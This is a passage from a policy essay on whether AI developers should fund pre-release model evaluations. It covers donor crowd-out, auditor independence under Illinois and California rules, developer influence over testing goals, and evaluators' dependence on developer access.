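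Lack of money therefore limits AI evaluation, though it is probably not the tightest limit on tests before release. Developer fees would deepen evaluations most if the same law also guaranteed evaluators enough time with the model.

### Whether other funders would stay

Fees add less money than they seem to if other funders stop contributing. For drug review, Congress had to write a condition into the law to maintain its own funding, and the FDA cut other work to meet it.

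AI evaluation has less government funding to lose. The greater risk is that donors will stop giving once they see that companies are paying. Suppose donors now give $20 million a year and a new developer fee raises $50 million a year. If every donor then stopped giving, evaluators' funding would still rise from $20 million to $50 million, but all of it would come from developers.

The loss would matter most for work that developers have little reason to want. A fund for mandatory evaluations might not pay for studying a model whose developer won't cooperate, or for showing that a test the whole industry relies on is misleading. METR calls independent funding "crucial" to pursuing its most promising research.

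Although Congress can promise to keep paying its share, no law can make a foundation keep giving. A fee could include a fixed portion for research that evaluators choose themselves, though the money would still come from developers. Alternatively, donors could stop paying for routine tests and spend more on independent research. This would be a good outcome, because donations have so far subsidised a safety check that developers could fund from very profitable products.

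METR refuses payment from AI companies for evaluations but accepts support from two public bodies, which suggests that the route the money takes matters. It might accept developers' money from a public pool, although its published policy doesn't address this.

### Keeping payment apart from the choice of evaluator

Both states prohibit paying an auditor a fee that depends on the result, such as $1 million for a favourable report and nothing for an unfavourable one. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may still have a reason to favour the developer.

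Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor every year, so future fees could be worth more to the auditor than the current one. An auditor who charges $1 million and expects to keep the client for another four years risks losing $4 million by writing a report the developer dislikes. The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover this expectation, since that would prevent auditors from working for the same developer twice. In Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported false readings despite certification and compulsory rotation.

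Auditors do have a reason to resist this pressure, because a reputation for leniency would make their reports worthless to investors, insurers and the public. But this works only if outsiders can recognise a lenient report. Illinois helps by requiring the developer to publish the report, although the published copy is redacted. Under AB 1405, the auditor must describe gaps in the evidence and access it was given, but does not have to give that report to anyone but the client.

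Having a public body assign evaluators would do much more to remove their hope of getting a contract renewed. Because so few teams are qualified, the body would have to choose on ability rather than at random, and it would then need protection from lobbying by both developers and evaluators.

Developers may also have legitimate objections to a particular team. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works with several companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. But a developer that can reject evaluators until it gets the one it wants is effectively choosing its own evaluator. The public body could let developers object on security grounds, decide whether each objection is sound, and publish how many objections each developer makes.

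So developers can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator, and the Gujarat trial supports this separation when it is combined with checks on the evaluators' work. The new state laws leave both payment and choice to the developer. Illinois could improve its system without a new fee by having the state pick each developer's auditor from a list of qualified firms, for a fixed term of several years. The developer would still pay, but the auditor would not depend on the developer to be hired or kept on.

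### Who would set the goals

The FDA negotiates its review goals with the companies that pay its fees. AI developers would want similar influence if they paid for evaluation, for example over how long tests take or which dangers evaluators look for. A fund that needed their agreement every few years might agree to less testing time to keep its income.

A legislature could avoid this by setting the charge with a permanent formula and leaving the goals to a public body. A fee doesn't have to be negotiated with the people who pay it. The FDA's fees give the industry bargaining power largely because they expire every five years. A permanent charge would remove the threat of expiry, but lawmakers would then have to arrange some other way to review the programme, since no deadline would force them to.

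Keeping developers out of the process entirely would be much harder, with or without fees, because they know more than anyone else about their own models. SB 813 creates no fee for developers, but it requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These companies share an interest in standards that are easy to meet, though they may be quick to point out each other's weaknesses. Malackowski and Malackowski report that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. The two companies may want oversight, or they may think the law requires little that they don't already do.

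Dependence on fees would be a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for drug reviewers because there are few frontier developers. Many companies pay into the FDA's pool, so losing one makes little difference. If five AI developers paid in proportion to revenue and the largest earned half of their combined revenue, it would supply $25 million of a $50 million pool. A bad year for that company, or a threat to move its business elsewhere, could put evaluators' jobs at risk. A reserve worth a year's spending would make the threat less effective, as would a rule that taxes cover any shortfall.

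Independence in setting goals seems the least secure of the conditions for developer funding to work well. A legislature can write that independence into the original law, but the industry can lobby to change the law for as long as it pays the charge.

### Access can work like payment

An evaluator with ample public funding still needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. UK AISI, a government institute, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would still have decided when the institute could start, even if the institute had had a larger public budget.

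Barnes acknowledges that free access gives METR a conflict of interest. Developers provide it for evaluations, and several have also given METR continuing access for its research. A company that has never paid METR could still withdraw this access if it disliked a report. It wouldn't need to make a threat, because evaluators already know what they might lose.

Developers can also set conditions on access. METR has described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under a nondisclosure agreement. It took no money from the developers, but the agreement gave it no right to reveal its findings outside the companies.

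The two parts of this dependence need different remedies. Evaluators can pay for ordinary use of a released model, so a fund could give them cash to replace free tokens. Developers that preferred to contribute credits could give them to a public body to distribute, so that no developer could cut off a particular critic. But only the developer can supply an unreleased model, its training records or the time of the engineers who built it.

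For those, evaluators would need a legal right to access. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions access requirements among the Illinois audit rules, which is a start, though the audits concern compliance with the developer's framework. A broader right could apply to any evaluator assigned by a public body and let the evaluator report refusals publicly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate the evaluators' work. Developers would have to bear the cost of supporting that work even if taxpayers or donors paid the evaluators in full.
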